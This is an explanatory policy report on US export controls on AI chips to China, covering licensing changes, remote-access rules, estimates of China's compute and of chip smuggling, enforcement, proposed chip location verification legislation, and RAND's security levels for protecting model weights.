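The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was necessary to restart Chinese shipments of rare earths, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. So a rule meant to slow China's AI development had also become a bargaining tool in a dispute over minerals.

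In December 2025 the administration went further and announced that it would let China buy the H200. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls it the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for sale there. An H200 does arithmetic between six and seven times as fast as an H20.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such licences. They would now consider each application for a chip with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, if it met several conditions:

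- Sales to China may not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American buyers need.
- Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of its sales in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users in China, Russia and several other countries.

The limit on volume was generous. If Nvidia had sold two million H200s in the United States, it could have applied to send one million to China, which would have provided more computing power than Huawei will produce in 2026. The chips also had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan, and the government collected a 25% tariff on them there.

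The head of the bureau pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Even so, deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). China let in the first batches in August but required each company to keep most of its allowance of up to 100,000 chips outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

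Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them without explanation. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, though several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. So for most of 2026, China's import policy did more than American licensing to keep these chips out of the country.

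### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese developer can use chips without importing them. It can rent time on chips in Malaysia, send its code and data over the internet, and download the trained model.

For years, Chinese companies could legally rent computing power from data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The 2023 rule required licences for data centres that Chinese companies owned abroad, but they could still rent from American or Malaysian companies.

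A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 controls the chips used for remote computing, though the bureau still does not treat remote computing in general as an export. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already exceed this limit have 90 days to get a licence, or they may be unable to buy more chips.

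An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40% of its peak speed, a cluster of that size would need about five months to perform the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek's R1, and more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The limit therefore prevents Chinese companies from renting a frontier-scale cluster without a licence, but they can still rent enough compute to reproduce older capabilities.

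The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one, so a company could apparently rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected providers. That would be awkward for one large training run but would work well for serving users or running small experiments.

The rule also restored licence requirements for many countries, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because chips sold there might end up in China. Sales to qualifying American companies in those five countries are exempt, but the supplier has to report them.

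| What a Chinese company wants to do | American rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Import an H200 or a weaker restricted chip from the United States | Licence needed, decided case by case |
| Import a more powerful AI chip | Licence needed, normally refused |
| Put restricted chips in its own data centre abroad | Licence needed, normally refused |
| Rent more than 12 million TPP from a foreign data centre | The data centre or its supplier needs a licence |
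| Rent less than that | No licence needed under the remote-access rule |

The remote-access rule works only if data centres know who their customers are. A subsidiary or reseller can hide a Chinese parent company, and a supplier breaks the rule only if it knows who will use the chips. The Biden administration proposed compulsory identity checks for cloud customers in January 2024 but never finished the regulation. CSIS compares these checks to the ones banks use to prevent money laundering. Identity checks would also help the government find out how much compute Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese customers, and none would say.

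### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk tried to count every AI chip available to Chinese companies, probably as of early 2026, and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips designed in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
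| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had counted worldwide. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models would need for training and use, was nearly the same. This agreement gives the estimates some support, but both have wide margins of error.

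About 1.8 million AI chips are inside China, or 9% of the world total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and finds a similar share, with about 10% of AI compute since 2022 ending up in China and 72% in the United States. Bringing in the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would raise the total inside China by a third.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use chips rented abroad for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader objected, with good reason, that this delay hardly matters for training, because the chips that have to exchange data quickly are all in the same building. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

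New production is even more unequal than the existing stock. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. That puts Huawei's output of computing power at less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of the estimate's range. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022.

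Some of that small output depends on foreign parts. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Epoch AI multiplies two ratios to estimate the output Huawei could sustain with Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
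| Usable high-bandwidth memory | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power produced | About 200 times | About 100 times |

Chinese memory production grows quickly in this projection, but Nvidia's chips improve so much that Huawei still produces only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. Epoch AI also compares the two companies by memory bandwidth, and on that measure Huawei reaches 3.2% of Nvidia's output that year.

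Export controls caused only part of this gap. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even without the controls. But Chinese companies have smuggled chips and rented the equivalent of a million H100s abroad, which suggests that they would have bought many more if they could have.

### What DeepSeek-R1 showed

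DeepSeek's R1 came out four months after OpenAI's o1-preview and matched o1 on some tests. CSIS treats DeepSeek's success as evidence that export controls can delay Chinese AI but not block it. According to CSIS, DeepSeek used both chips bought before the bans and chips obtained despite them.

Epoch AI guesses that training o1 took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times its estimate for R1. It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and that the later reasoning training took relatively little compute. If either assumption is wrong, the actual difference could be much larger or smaller than tenfold.

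Ordinary progress can explain part of the difference. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, followed in December. If software efficiency improves 10-fold a year, Ho's central guess, seven months of progress would reduce the compute needed about 4-fold. DeepSeek would have needed only a further 2.6-fold reduction from its own ideas, from copying OpenAI's approach, or from training on other models' answers.

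R1 is also a poor test of the stricter controls, because DeepSeek trained its base model, V3, on H800s, which were legal to buy until October 2023. V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours. In principle, all the H800s that Chinese companies bought during the chip's year on the market could have completed it in about a day. No realistic limit on a country's chips would prevent a single training run of that size.

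DeepSeek's next step shows the compute shortage more clearly. It tried to train a successor, R2, on Huawei's chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia hardware. SemiAnalysis also reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that Western hardware still generated most of its answers.

Other Chinese developers describe the same shortage. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu, said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Executives who want more chips have a reason to stress such problems, but the gap in chip production makes the claim plausible.

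R1 counts against the idea that export controls can stop Chinese developers from matching a recent American model. But it doesn't show that compute no longer matters, because a developer with efficient methods and ten times the chips could have trained R1, tested many more ideas for its successor, and served far more people.

### Do the controls help Chinese chipmakers?

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market did the United States a disservice (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). A common version of this argument is that the controls give Huawei customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia, and that the revenue helps Huawei catch up.

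Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). CSIS says Beijing has used the export controls to justify large investments in other chip designers, such as Biren and Moore Threads.

Software may be the more important benefit to Huawei. Nvidia's programming tools improved over many years because leading AI developers kept finding faults in them. Chinese developers now have to use Ascend chips for more of their work, so they can help improve Huawei's tools in the same way. They may also share more about their models with Huawei than American companies share with Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks this process could make Huawei's chips improve faster than their specifications suggest, although it is only beginning and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

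Huawei can't quickly increase its output to serve more customers while memory and factory capacity limit it, so the controls on chipmaking equipment and memory matter as much as those on chips. If the United States restricted only finished chips, it would raise demand for Chinese ones and leave Chinese manufacturers free to meet it. With both kinds of control, much of the extra demand goes unmet or raises prices.

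A side effect of the equipment and memory controls is that they give China a strong reason to build these industries itself. CXMT, its largest memory maker, may increase its capacity for high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI calculates that, even under optimistic assumptions about further growth, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia could make in 2028.

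Selling more American chips to China is also unlikely to change its plans now. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20. When Washington allowed H200 sales months later, Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Chinese leaders might have felt less urgency if the controls had never existed, but by 2026 they were pursuing self-reliance even when they could buy American chips.

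Scarcity has also pushed Chinese developers to use their chips more efficiently. SemiAnalysis mentions processing many users' requests together and using separate machines to read a question and write the answer. American companies can adopt the methods DeepSeek publishes, so these gains may not narrow the gap between the two countries. But they help everyone who wants to run a capable model on a small budget, including people the export controls never targeted.

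## How many chips are smuggled and how the rules are enforced

A single smuggled order can include enough chips to reproduce an older AI capability. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s that one smuggler reportedly handled for a customer in China. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips would need about seven weeks to perform the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for training DeepSeek's R1.

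No agency is likely to stop every shipment of that size. But the export controls are meant to limit how many chips China has in total, and 2,400 chips hardly change the total. Smuggling would defeat that purpose only on a much larger scale.

Until October 2022, Chinese companies could buy the best chips legally, so researchers had little reason to estimate how many were smuggled. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) explained why the incentive to smuggle would grow after that. The export controls set a fixed limit on performance, so each new generation of chips widens the gap between what Chinese companies can buy legally and what everyone else can buy. Chinese buyers may also pay more for chips as AI becomes more useful. By 2025, CNAS had found hardware details for 22 notable models developed entirely in China, and only two of them had been trained on Chinese chips.

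### Early estimates

Grunewald and Aird thought that hundreds of controlled chips would reach China in 2023, with a 95% range of 25 to 5,000. They then asked how many chips smugglers could move by two routes in 2025 if the smugglers aimed for large quantities and nobody introduced new countermeasures.

| Route | Chips in 2025 (95% range) | Computing power per dollar lost to smuggling costs |
|---|---|---|
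| Many shell companies place small orders with distributors | 1,500 (10–190,000) | 20% |
| A few working cloud companies act as fronts and order in bulk | 14,000 (900–210,000) | 3% |

The front company in the second route serves real customers, which gives it a plausible reason to order thousands of chips, although manufacturers vet large buyers more strictly. Grunewald and Aird's overall estimate was 5,500 chips, with a range of 150 to 200,000. This was lower than their estimate for the second route, partly because they suspected that large-scale smuggling is harder than it looks.

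Smuggling chips turned out to be easier than Grunewald and Aird expected. CNAS's median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, 25 times what the two had forecast for 2025, though within their forecast's range. Grunewald and Aird published in the same month that the United States stopped sales of the A800 and H800, which gave Chinese companies a new reason to buy from smugglers.

CNAS started from reports by six news outlets and used a simulation based on the same two routes. The simulation repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain input, such as the number of front companies or the size of their orders, to produce a range of totals. For 2024, the range was 10,000 to several hundred thousand smuggled chips. These would have supplied between 1% and 40% of the AI training capacity China acquired that year, with a median estimate of 10%.

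As a rough check, the CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for individual cards about 400. These averages implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The researchers called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate their stock, and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

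### Dividing known cases by the chance of detection

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of smuggled chips in two separate ways, first from chips leaving legitimate suppliers (diversion) and then from chips going on sale in China (resale). Every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

Epoch AI collected the chip diversion cases from 2024 and 2025 that prosecutors or journalists had made public. Together they involved about 282,000 H100-equivalents.

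| Alleged source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 27,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the total, and no court has settled how many chips from either reached China. American prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed them on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors state explicitly that $510 million of the servers reached China, though other passages suggest that most of them did.

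Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 missing. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In its model, Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

Investigators and journalists also miss some smuggling altogether. If they detect a share r of it, the total is

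documented chips ÷ r.

Nobody has measured the detection rate, r. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, influenced by research finding that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and about 33% of corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate than for some other illegal trades because investigators who catch a regular smuggler can often trace earlier shipments. The main text of its report gives a range of 10% to 80%, but a note gives 10% to 60%. Without any discount for unproven cases, the estimated total of smuggled chips varies widely across these ranges.

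| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million |
| 60% | 470,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 |

The highest total is eight times the lowest, although all four start from the same cases.

Epoch AI then reduces the documented total, because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some diverted chips may never have reached China. Its resulting estimate of diverted chips has a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. At a detection rate of about 25%, the median implies that roughly 130,000 of the documented H100-equivalents reached China, less than half the number alleged.

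A single detection rate may also be misleading, because a scheme that moves billions of dollars of servers is probably easier to notice than one that moves a few hundred chips. If investigators detect half of what large schemes move but only a tenth of what small ones move, the total before discounts would be about 800,000 (252,000 ÷ 0.5 plus 30,000 ÷ 0.1), not 1.1 million.

### Counting sellers inside China

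The resale estimate needs no detection rate for shipments. It uses what reporters learned from sellers in China, where selling these chips is legal and sellers therefore have less reason to hide. The formula is

chips smuggled = sellers × chips per seller ÷ share sold through intermediaries.

Reporters found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, and Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150. It assumes a typical seller handled between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, a range from CNAS. Some buyers arrange their own imports without using sellers that reporters could find, so Epoch AI assumes intermediaries handle about 82% of the trade.

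With 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each, near the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale, the formula gives 117,000 ÷ 0.82, or about 143,000 chips in 2024. This is very close to CNAS's median, as expected, because the inputs are largely the same. Intermediaries would have sold fewer than 8,000 chips if both inputs were at the bottom of their ranges, and 1.8 million if both were at the top.

The number of sellers in 2025 is less certain because reporters published fewer counts. One investigation found that sellers sold more than $1 billion of chips in the three months after the United States stopped sales of the H20 in April. A single company accounted for about $400 million of that. Epoch AI therefore allows for much larger sellers during those months.

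For 2024 and 2025 together, the resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Combining and comparing the estimates

Epoch AI combined the two methods by repeatedly drawing a total from each and taking a weighted average that favored the diversion estimate. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

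The combined median is closer to the resale estimate, even though the diversion estimate has more weight, because both distributions include a few very high totals and averaging a typical value with a very high one gives a high result. Epoch AI notes that averaging also narrows the range. The narrower range is justified only if the two methods go wrong for different reasons, but some of their evidence overlaps. Several cases appear in both databases, and some of the servers on sale in China in 2025 may have come from the alleged Supermicro scheme.

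| Source | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100-equivalents, both years (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 | No estimate | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | Uses CNAS's estimate | 216,000 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI and ChinaTalk disagree more about which chips were smuggled than about how many. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which is more than twice as fast as the H100. Its estimate of the total is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips and 47% higher in H100-equivalents.

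The agreement between the three sources is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its resale model from CNAS. All three also rely on largely the same news reports.

Malaysian trade data provide a check that doesn't depend on investigators or sellers. They show $3.8 billion of recorded imports and $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is large enough to investigate, but it can't be converted into a number of smuggled chips. It could have innocent explanations. For example, two customs offices may classify the same server differently, or imported equipment may stay in Malaysia.

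If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of the AI compute inside China at the end of 2025, and about 3% of the world's. At the low end of the range, investigators have already found most of the smuggling. At the high end, smugglers supplied more of China's compute than legal imports and Chinese factories combined. The evidence is good enough to conclude that smuggling matters, but not to show whether enforcement is improving each year.

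### Prosecutions and the agency behind them

Prosecutors have proved much less smuggling than they allege. One company's plea deal covers 1,776 H100s that investigators believe reached China, while the Supermicro case involves about 80 times as much computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls, had put a hold on shipments to the suspected intermediary in the Supermicro case long before the indictment became public.

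Other countries can prosecute under their own laws. In 2025, Singapore charged three people with fraud in a case involving $390 million of servers, which news reports linked to Nvidia chips.

The less likely smugglers are to be caught, the larger a fine must be to deter them. One seller in Epoch AI's list received about $103 million for hardware that cost about $50 million at manufacturers' prices, a profit of $53 million before expenses. Suppose authorities catch a quarter of such deals, take back the profit and add a fine. The fine would have to exceed $159 million for such deals to lose money on average. If authorities catch only a tenth, it would have to exceed $477 million. CNAS estimates that several of the cases reported in 2024 could each have brought penalties of more than $200 million, which would be enough at the higher detection rate but not at the lower one.

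A shell company may also have no money to pay a fine, and American courts can't easily reach a seller in China. Prison sentences and the loss of future supplies may therefore matter more than fines to the people who run these schemes.

Catching more smugglers takes staff and better information. Grunewald and Aird recommended in 2023 that Congress give the bureau roughly $50 million more. Two years later, CNAS found that the bureau's enforcement budget had fallen after inflation, even though the bureau had taken on new controls against Russia and on AI chips. Smugglers had probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while the bureau spent $55 million a year enforcing all export controls. The White House asked Congress to raise the bureau's total budget from $191 million to $313 million for 2026. CNAS thought the extra spending might pay for itself through fines.

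The bureau also lacks a record of who owns each chip. Grunewald and Aird proposed a registry in which exporters would report every foreign sale of controlled chips. Inspectors could then pick chips at random and ask their owners to show them. A similar proposal from CNAS would also cover later changes of ownership, since a chip can pass through several companies before it reaches China.

Some lawmakers think officials also failed to act on what they knew. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records to find out whether the government mishandled a diversion investigation in Singapore.

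### Licences for five transit countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), limits remote computing and requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The licences are meant to let officials examine a sale before the chips leave, whereas a prosecution usually begins after they have arrived.

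Three years earlier, Grunewald and Aird had suggested that officials investigate such a requirement. Their list of ten likely transit countries included all of these except Brazil. They looked for countries with weak rule of law and enough legitimate demand for AI chips that a big order would not stand out. They also gave some weight to a government's relations with China and to whether many people spoke Chinese.

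Smugglers can respond by moving to countries where exporters don't need a licence. To address this, the rule lets the Commerce Secretary add countries after consulting other officials. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls on their own purchases. Exporters and data centres must find out whether someone in China owns or controls their customer, directly or through other companies.

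The bureau will accept comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. The new licences are too recent to have affected the estimates. Their effect will depend on whether officials can tell a real cloud company from a front, which was also the difficulty with the second route that Grunewald and Aird described.

### What Nvidia told the Senate

Nvidia long denied that smugglers were taking its most advanced chips to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, abandoned that position before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026).

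Huang said he learned in 2024 of an American investigation into Megaspeed. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to examine some of the chips in its data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. This shows a weakness of relying on manufacturers to enforce the rules. Nvidia had noticed warning signs and had the power to inspect its customer's sites, but it did not stop selling to Megaspeed until at least five months after Huang learned of the investigation.

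In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. This claim does not address how thoroughly Nvidia checked whether customers were diverting chips. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone, and announced a chief compliance officer, a head of global intelligence and a board committee on export controls.

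Huang's testimony settles whether Nvidia's chips are smuggled, but he did not estimate how many. In his opening statement, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also complained about Chinese developers who remotely use American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). A search for missing chips would not detect this use, because the chips are where the exporter said they would be.

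### How a chip can show where it is

CNAS recommended that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. The usual proposal relies on the time a signal takes to travel. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip replies at once. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after t seconds, the chip can be no farther away than

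d = c × t ÷ 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. The division by two accounts for the return journey.

Suppose a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 10 milliseconds. The chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. A chip moved to Shenzhen, more than 2,500 kilometres away, could not reply in time. Slow equipment can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

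The server must also verify that the reply came from the right chip, since a smuggler could leave another computer in Singapore to answer instead. Recent Nvidia chips can already prove their identity and configuration to a distant computer, a feature called remote attestation. The scheme fails if someone extracts the secret that a chip uses to prove its identity.

*The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports compulsory verification, says the method is accurate to about 50 miles. Even at the speed of light, a signal takes half a millisecond to travel that far and back, and real networks are slower, so this precision would need servers close to the chips. Showing that a chip is outside China is much easier in most places, because a margin of several hundred kilometres is often enough.

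Location checks can identify chips whose location isn't confirmed, but can't find those chips. A smuggler can disconnect a chip or never install the software. The manufacturer would still know from the missing replies which chips to ask about and who bought them. In the Megaspeed case, someone had to compare import records with a count of chips at each site to discover that 50,000 were missing. Regular location checks could have revealed this much earlier. They would do little about chips already smuggled into China.

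### Industry's objections

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, said in March 2026 that tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about the conversation.

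Nvidia's actions support Foster's account, which would be weak evidence by itself. The company has developed software called Fleet Intelligence, which Huang described to the Senate as a way to detect smuggling. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Nvidia said on November 30 that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt it. The software can track processors for US government audits. The CAIS Action Fund also says working prototypes of signal-based location checks exist on H100s.

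It is more reasonable to worry about whether the checks would work worldwide. Trade associations want tests at that scale before the law requires anything. Legitimate chips will sometimes fail a check because of a slow or broken connection. If a million chips reported regularly and one in a thousand failed for innocent reasons, investigators would have to sort through a thousand false alarms. The CAIS Action Fund replies that nobody can test a system worldwide before deploying it. Starting gradually, with no penalty for a single failed check, would address much of the concern on both sides.

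Nvidia has also warned against "backdoors" and "kill switches", meaning hidden access to a chip and ways to disable it remotely. A hostile government that found either could use it too. A location check needs neither, because it measures only how long the chip takes to reply and doesn't reveal what the chip is computing. The bill says it must not be read as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch.

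Customers may still dislike having to report where their chips are. Under the bill, the exporter would hold this information and notify the government only when it had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The CAIS Action Fund points out that operators already record each chip's temperature and power use, which can reveal more about their work than an approximate location. That comparison is less reassuring for foreign customers, who may worry that the United States could later demand more.

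Trade groups argue that tracking would make American chips less competitive. Supporters of the bill expect it to make them more competitive in countries with a high risk of smuggling. If officials can't tell which buyers divert chips, honest buyers need licences too. In the five transit countries, only qualifying American companies are now exempt from the licence requirement. An owner that could prove its chips had stayed in Malaysia would have a better case for a licence.

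Some data centres have no internet connection, for security reasons, so they can't answer signals from outside. The bill lets them rely instead on inspections, or on certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips.

### Where the bills stand

The Chip Security Act was not law as of December 4, 2026, but it had a good chance of passing. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. In July, senators included it in a package of amendments to the annual defence bill, along with a bill to stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and another on chipmaking equipment (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China objected to all three bills.

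On the day Huang testified, Scott gave the last approval the three bills needed to join the final package, Faisal reports. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but a similar chip measure was dropped from the previous year's bill after Nvidia lobbied against it.

Even if the Chip Security Act passes, it may not require signal-based checks. The version that the House committee approved would have the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including inspections and certification. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, notes that the text describes the inspections only as "periodic". A company that knew the date could bring in borrowed chips or move suspicious ones out. Random or short-notice visits,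 like those nuclear inspectors make, would be harder to prepare for.

The same version gives the department up to a year after the law takes effect to impose the requirement. If smugglers keep moving chips at the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2025, another 480,000 H100-equivalents could reach China in that time. The department could act sooner, and Nvidia's own software requirement may cover some of the gap.

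The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would instead pay people to report violations, and the Senate's version would also protect employees who report their own companies. The Senate had passed it unanimously by July 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a companion bill the month before the Senate vote. The act still needed a full House vote and the president's signature, according to Rocco in *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

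CNAS recommended a whistleblower programme modelled on the one for American securities law, in which a whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of the penalty. On a penalty of $200 million, that would be $20 million to $60 million. A broker or warehouse manager could earn more by reporting a smuggling operation than by taking part in it. Tips from insiders could also reveal smuggling that location checks would miss, such as a cloud company whose chips are all in the right place but whose owner is hiding a Chinese parent company.

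## Protecting model weights from theft

Export controls make it harder to train a powerful model, but someone who steals a finished one doesn't need to train it. Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but that a cluster of only a few chips can run it.

The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte. The smuggled order of 2,400 H100s would have needed weeks to train a model like DeepSeek's R1, but the same chips could run more than 130 copies of a stolen model the size of Kimi K3 as soon as they were installed, at about eighteen H100s per copy.

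Protecting model weights becomes more important as compute controls weaken. A group that smuggles or rents a modest number of chips may have too few to train a frontier model but plenty to run a stolen one. Training thresholds don't affect a group that steals weights, because it skips the training run.

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) points out that a thief who has a model's weights needs only computing power to run it and knowledge of its design, which the weights may reveal. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

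A theft is also impossible to undo. Training leaves many copies of a model on many chips, and Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem even when the developer wants to cooperate. RAND cites leaked models from Meta and Mistral, and considers at least one of them to have been among the best at the time.

### Weights, methods and answers

A developer's training methods and its models' answers can also help a rival catch up, but the rival still has to train its own model.

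| What the rival obtains | What the rival still needs | What the rival gains | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Chips to run the model | The whole model, at once | Few copies, closely guarded |
| Training methods | Chips, data and staff for a training run | A cheaper way to build this model and later ones | Limits on who knows the whole method |
| Answers | A decent model to start from, and further training | Part of the model's ability | Detecting and blocking the customer |

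Protecting a model's weights may do nothing to protect its training methods or outputs. A researcher can still describe a training method to a friend, and a customer can still save a million of the model's answers.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It sorted attackers into five classes by their skill and resources, then defined a security level (SL) to stop each class. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

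| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | Limits on who can open sensitive files, multi-factor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive activity, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
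| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks except for models in use, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

Extra layers of security help a great deal if they are independent. An attacker with a 50% chance of getting through each layer has a 25% chance of getting through two, 6% for four and 0.4% for eight. This calculation doesn't hold for an employee with access to several layers, and RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

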